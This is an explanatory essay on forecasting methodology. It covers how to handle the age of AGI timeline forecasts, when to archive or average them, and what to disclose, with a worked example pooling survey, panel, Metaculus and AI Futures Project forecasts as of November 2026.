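Some people go further and argue from the record that because forecasters keep moving their AGI dates earlier, they should have made a larger change the first time. They conclude that anyone forecasting now should choose a date earlier than the current consensus.

The argument has a sound basis in the law of iterated expectations. A coherent forecaster can't expect to revise their forecast in a particular direction, so someone who is fairly sure they will give an earlier date next year should give an earlier date now.

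But a run of revisions in one direction doesn't prove that anyone made this mistake. Suppose a forecaster thinks that each year has a 10% chance of a breakthrough, which would bring their expected date nine years earlier, and a 90% chance of none, which would push it back by one year. The expected change is

0.1 × (−9) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.

This forecaster is coherent, yet has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of revising to a later date seven years in a row. The chance of breakthroughs in two successive years is only 1%, so a string of large moves towards earlier dates is better evidence of underreaction than a string of small moves towards later ones.

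The argument also applies only to individuals or to a group whose members stay the same. When the members change, the group's median forecast can keep moving in one direction even if every forecaster is coherent.

Extrapolating from the latest change in the forecast has worked poorly on Metaculus. After the median fell to 2032 in August 2020, someone using this method would have chosen an even earlier date, but the median returned to 2047 by October 2021. Using the method again then would have meant choosing a date later than 2047, just before the steepest fall on record. A quiet year can't explain a 15-year move, so Alexander may be right that forecasters overreacted to GPT-3, although changes in who was forecasting could also have contributed.

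Errors on many separate questions would be stronger evidence than one series of revisions, but the results are mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's panels underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and LiveCodeBench Pro. In the 2025 survey, forecasts were too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% against an outcome of 82%), too high on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified (88% against 80.9%), and close on FrontierMath. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found no evidence that Metaculus forecasters were biased in either direction when it pooled all the AI tournament questions it examined.

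It therefore seems reasonable to raise the next benchmark forecast from one of the institute's panels a little, but not to move everyone's AGI date earlier, because the argument doesn't show by how many years. It is more useful to ask forecasters what date they expect to give a year from now. If P8 says 2044 today but expects to say 2040 next year, P8 can correct the forecast now, and the compiler doesn't have to guess the size of the correction.

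### Publishing old and new forecasts side by side

A compiler who wants to publish the old forecasts can put them next to the current ones, with the dates in the headings. For the invented pool on 1 November 2023, using ChatGPT's release to divide the two, the table could look like this:

| | Archived forecasts, before ChatGPT | Current forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of answering | June to October 2022 | January to October 2023 |
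| Forecasters | P1 to P4 | P2, P3 and P5 to P8 |
| Mean | 2052.8 | 2039.8 |
| Range | 2046 to 2060 | 2034 to 2044 |
| Open to revision | No | Yes |

There is no "overall" column because averaging the two means would give 2046.3, a figure that has no clear information date and counts P2 and P3 twice. The row of names shows that only P2 and P3 are in both columns, so readers won't mistake the 13-year difference for a change of mind. P2 and P3 moved their forecasts by 11 years on average, which is worth stating below the table.

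If the archived and current forecasts used different definitions of AGI, each column needs to include its own definition, and the compiler shouldn't connect the two results with a line on a chart.

Hadshar labels the XPT column "as of 31st Oct 2022" and says early in the post that the forecasters are no longer updating. But in the summary, Hadshar writes in the present tense that superforecasters "predict" a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060. Someone who copied only that line in July 2023 would have presented a forecast from before ChatGPT as current.

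The Forecasting Research Institute created a similar risk in 2025, when a post looking ahead to the questions due in 2030 repeated the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 9% for AGI by 2030 without dating them in that sentence. The post makes clear elsewhere that the forecasts date from 2022, but search results and quotations often show only one sentence. A reader could easily conclude that superforecasters still gave AGI by 2030 a 1% chance after an AI system had won Olympiad gold.

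Old human forecasts can also serve as a baseline for judging newer AI models. In 2026 the institute claimed in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI models were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast*. It said the human forecasts came from July 2024 and were made by individuals working largely alone, with little updating, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Labelling the baseline "individual superforecasters, July 2024" would tell readers which superforecasters the models were compared with, though it wouldn't settle whether the comparison is fair.

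## Applying the steps to AGI forecasts published in 2026

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reported the results of the fourth ESPAI wave in September 2026. The researchers had answered in December 2024, so their forecasts were about 21 months old by then, though readers could easily take them for views from autumn 2026. Suppose someone compiling AGI forecasts on 15 November 2026 has to decide what to do with these results.

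### What the researchers said, and when

Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of FAOL by 2098. Portfolio is a secondary source, and it gives the HLMI date from the 2022 survey as 2059, while the journal article by Grace and colleagues gives 2060. A compiler should therefore take the figures for every wave from AI Impacts' own papers.

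The new answers replace those from October 2023, which put HLMI at 2047 and FAOL at 2116. The HLMI date is now 5 years earlier and the FAOL date 18 years earlier, but the time remaining fell by similar proportions, from 24 years to 18 for HLMI and from 93 to 74 for FAOL. The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 can't easily explain the earlier dates, because both were already out when the 2023 respondents answered.

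The researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, rose from 5% to 10%. It had stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023, so public alarm is harder to rule out as a cause of the new forecast dates than of the 2023 ones.

The AI Impacts survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, about 10% of whom responded, and those companies now publish less at such venues. If their researchers expect AGI sooner than other researchers do, as the heads of their companies say they do, the survey's dates are somewhat later than the whole field would give.

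The slow publication had already misled readers before September. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues called the October 2023 wave the most recent large survey of experts. It was the most recent one published, but newer responses had existed for over a year.

### The newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. Its June post, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives a median year for AGI of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. AGI here means AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

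Both years assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median chance that most of its members will agree by 2100 that AGI exists was 80%. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until some years later. This estimate is approximate because the two medians come from separate questions. Even so, listing 2050 beside the ESPAI's 2042 without stating the condition would make the two groups look closer than they are.

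On 26 July 2026, the Metaculus median was 23 August 2028 for weak AGI and October 2032 for strong AGI. In a copy from August 2025, the median for weak AGI was April 2027, so it moved 16 months later in about 11 months. The expected wait for weak AGI grew from about 20 months to 25, even though AI models had improved a great deal in between.

One possible reason is that the weak question requires one system to pass four specific tests, and someone has to run them, so a forecaster can be impressed by new models and still expect a late date. Another is that different people were answering. Whatever the reason, someone who had moved the 2025 forecasts earlier to allow for the new models would have moved them in the wrong direction.

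The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes forecasts by named people, who revise them every few months. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave their 16 August forecasts for when an "Automated Coder" would be developed. They define this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

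Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a newer forecast on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development down by much. A company with AI at this level would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

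Cybernews, an online publication, also polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The first two groups total 46.6%, so the median respondent expected AGI in three to five years, or between 2029 and 2031.

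| Source | Dates of answering | Milestone | Conditions | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, fourth wave | December 2024 | HLMI: every task; FAOL: every occupation | Science continues undisrupted (wording of the 2023 wave) | 2042; 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April to May 2026 | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Arrival before 2100 | 2050 (experts); 2047 (superforecasters) |
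| Metaculus, weak question | Up to 26 July 2026 | One system passes four tests | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, strong question | Up to 26 July 2026 | Two-hour Turing test, robotics and expert knowledge | None | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, August | 16 August 2026 | Automated Coder | Development as fast as technically feasible | November 2027; January 2029; January 2030 |
| Playtech, on the Cybernews poll | 1 to 9 October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks, at the level of a well-trained person | None reported | 2029 to 2031 |
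| Lifland and colleagues, November | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

The conditions in the last row matter because the same authors argue, in the same post, for pausing or slowing frontier AI. If companies or governments did so, the forecast would no longer apply, whereas a Metaculus forecaster has to allow for that possibility in the date they give.

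### Whether any event since December 2024 was a shock

The earliest candidate is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI announced one of them, o3, on 20 December 2024. The ESPAI was collecting responses that month, so some respondents may have answered after the announcement. "Mixed" is therefore the safest label for the survey.

Another survey shows how the announcement of o3 changed forecasts of benchmark scores. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes the survey, which was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, so the organisers could compare answers from before and after the announcement. Among people who answered before it, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was lower than the score o3 had reached by the end of 2024. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* adds that later respondents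 gave much higher forecasts.

That is good evidence of a shock to forecasts of mathematics scores, but forecast dates for AGI moved later. Metaculus's median for strong AGI went from 2031 in January 2025 to 2033 in February 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

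Newspapers made that revision look larger than it was. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* contrasted the group's original 2027 with a new date from Kokotajlo of "around 2030". But 2027 had been the most likely single year, and a forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median later than its most likely year. Kokotajlo said at the time that the group's dates had already been later than 2027 when it published the original scenario. Longterm Wiki, summarising a clarification by the group, lists several outlets that compared old most-likely years with new medians. A compiler who took both numbers from the press would have recorded too large a revision, because part of the difference came from comparing two different statistics.

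The effect of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, on forecasts is easier to test because Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast the same milestone before and after it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives both forecasters' medians as of 2 April and from about three months earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Lifland, Automated Coder |
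|---|---|---|
| About January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 2 April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 16 August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Their medians moved by about a year and a half between January and April, but by only six to eight months between April and August, the period that includes Mythos Preview. In August they said their dates hadn't changed much.

The larger move also had several causes. Kokotajlo and colleagues listed new measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, results for three recent models, and a faster estimated trend. One of those models, Claude Opus 4.6, also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the level he thought AI had to reach. These two forecasters changed their forecasts more over three months of accumulating evidence than after the spring's most prominent release, so a rule based on release dates would have missed the larger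 move.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September, is the hardest release to judge. The Cybernews poll came a month later, but nobody had asked the same 103 people before, so it can't show whether their forecasts changed. Kokotajlo and Lifland of AI Futures did give forecasts before and after the release. In August, Kokotajlo gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. By November, both expected it in 2027.

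They attribute this mainly to an estimate by METR, though, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the group. METR's estimate therefore contradicted the assumption that had led the group, in December 2025, to move its dates later.

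*Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post from November, says that many people were also rethinking their dates because of the METR report, and covers several of them. This looks like a revision cluster, which makes the METR report the best candidate for a capability shock since December 2024. The post also gives two reasons for caution. It argues that people should have made many of these updates months earlier, based on what the AI companies were already saying, and it raises the concern that some are now overreacting. The people it covers also read and talk to one another. It is too early to know whether the panel, AI researchers or most Metaculus users will revise their dates too.

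### Three ways to treat the old answers

The table shows which forecasts each rule would keep on 15 November 2026. It includes only the AI Futures authors' latest forecast, from November, and leaves out FAOL for now.

| Rule | What remains | Range of median dates |
|---|---|---|
| 24-month age limit | Everything | 2027 to 2050 |
| 18-month age limit | Everything except the ESPAI | 2027 to 2050 |
| Cut-off at Mythos Preview | Everything except the ESPAI; the panel may be mixed | 2027 to 2050 |
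| Cut-off at GPT-6 Astra | Cybernews poll and AI Futures | 2027 to 2031 |
| Cut-off at the METR report | AI Futures | 2027 |

An 18-month limit would have excluded the ESPAI before its publication, and a 24-month limit will exclude it by the end of December 2026. Surveys of this size take a long time to publish, so a compiler who wants one in the pool needs either a longer limit for it or a separate column for archived answers.

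Dropping the ESPAI doesn't change the range, because the panel's forecasts are more recent and give later dates for AGI. So the conclusion that some well-informed groups expect AGI around the middle of the century holds even if December 2024 is too long ago, but it depends on which event sets the cut-off. A cut-off at Astra's release removes both the panel and the July Metaculus medians, leaving no median later than 2031.

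This is because the two remaining sources are a poll of 103 researchers that used an easier definition and a group whose members already expected very early dates in August, not because the people with late dates changed their minds. The panel's forecasts might have changed a lot since May or hardly at all. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the panel every month, so it could quickly ask the members again and see how the same people's answers had changed. Until then, it is better to keep the panel's answers, labeled with their date, than to treat the lack of newer ones as agreement with the AI Futures Project.

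Leaving out the ESPAI has a larger effect on the list's forecasts from AI researchers. The ESPAI covers the largest group of them, which expects HLMI in 2042. Without it, the only figure for AI researchers alone comes from the Cybernews poll and is more than a decade earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes AI scientists, but its expert median also covers economists, policy researchers and industry leaders. Some of the gap between the poll and the ESPAI may be real, but the poll is much smaller, uses a definition that is easier to meet and counts people who think AGI already exists.

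Giving the ESPAI half weight only makes sense if someone intends to average the sources. Take the ESPAI's HLMI date, the panel's experts and Metaculus's strong question:

- with equal weights, (2042 + 2050 + 2032.8) / 3 = 2041.6
- with half weight for the ESPAI, (0.5 × 2042 + 2050 + 2032.8) / 2.5 = 2041.5
- without the ESPAI, (2050 + 2032.8) / 2 = 2041.4

How the compiler treats the old survey changes the result by about two months. But if the compiler uses the same survey's FAOL date of 2098, the equally weighted average becomes 2060.3, almost 19 years later. In this example, which of the survey's forecasts the compiler uses matters far more than how much they discount it for age.

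Shifting isn't realistic for this survey because no published data show the same ESPAI respondents answering again after December 2024. The AI Futures forecasters did answer repeatedly, but they forecast different milestones and follow the evidence far more closely than most researchers.

### Why these dates belong in a list

The average of 2041.6 combines dates for machines that can do every task, AI that beats strong professionals at non-physical work, and a system that passes a fixed set of tests, so it isn't a forecast of any one event. If the Metaculus system had arrived by 2042 but HLMI hadn't, nobody could say whether the average had been right.

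The table gives no consistent way to convert the dates to one definition. HLMI includes physical work and the panel's definition mostly doesn't, so the panel's milestone ought to come sooner, but its date is later than the ESPAI's. The two groups disagree about AI as well as using different definitions, and the published numbers don't separate the effects of these two differences.

Sarma and colleagues note that a question's framing can move the answer by ten to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Combining HLMI and FAOL, as Adamczewski did, is a defensible way to summarise one survey, because the same organisation put both questions to the same kind of respondents. That doesn't justify adding forecasts about a Turing test and an automated programmer.

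Listing forecasts separately also shows disagreement that an average would hide. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast the same milestone on the same day in August, using the same evidence and under the same condition. Their medians were 26 months apart, and they were 90% sure of an Automated Coder by 2030 and 2070 respectively. No staleness rule could have reduced that gap, because the forecasts were equally old.

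Averaging is reasonable within a row, where people answered the same question under the same conditions. For example, the three August medians for an Automated Coder have a mean of December 2028. The age of a forecast still matters, because in November the same three people were among the authors who expected an even more capable AI in 2027.

### What to disclose with an aggregate

Whoever publishes a combined forecast, or a list like this one, should give readers enough to redo the work:

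- the first and last day on which people answered, for every source, together with its definition and conditions and whether its date is a median or a most likely year
- the staleness rule, stated exactly enough for someone else to apply it
- the date on which the compiler chose the rule, and whether they had already seen the forecasts
- the result under at least one other rule

Of the items to report, compilers are most likely to leave out the date on which they chose their rule. Someone who picks a rule in November 2026 can see that an Astra cut-off leaves only early dates and that a 24-month limit keeps the late ones. Disclosing when the rule was chosen doesn't remove the temptation to pick one for its result, but it gives readers a reason to look closely at the alternatives.

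The compiler can choose events for the next update in advance. Sarma and colleagues suggest a reassessment if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. These events would be fairer triggers than a list of products because neither depends on when a particular model is released, but someone would have to decide who measures them.

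The alternative rule should be one that could change the conclusion. Reporting an 18-month limit beside a 24-month one would look thorough here and leave the range exactly as it was. A useful note under the list might read:

People gave these forecasts between December 2024 and 10 November 2026. The list uses a 24-month age limit, which was chosen on 15 November 2026, after all the forecasts had been seen. The forecasts are not averaged because their definitions of AGI differ. An 18-month limit would remove the large survey of AI researchers. A cut-off at the release of GPT-6 Astra would also remove the expert panel and the July Metaculus medians, leaving no median later than 2031.
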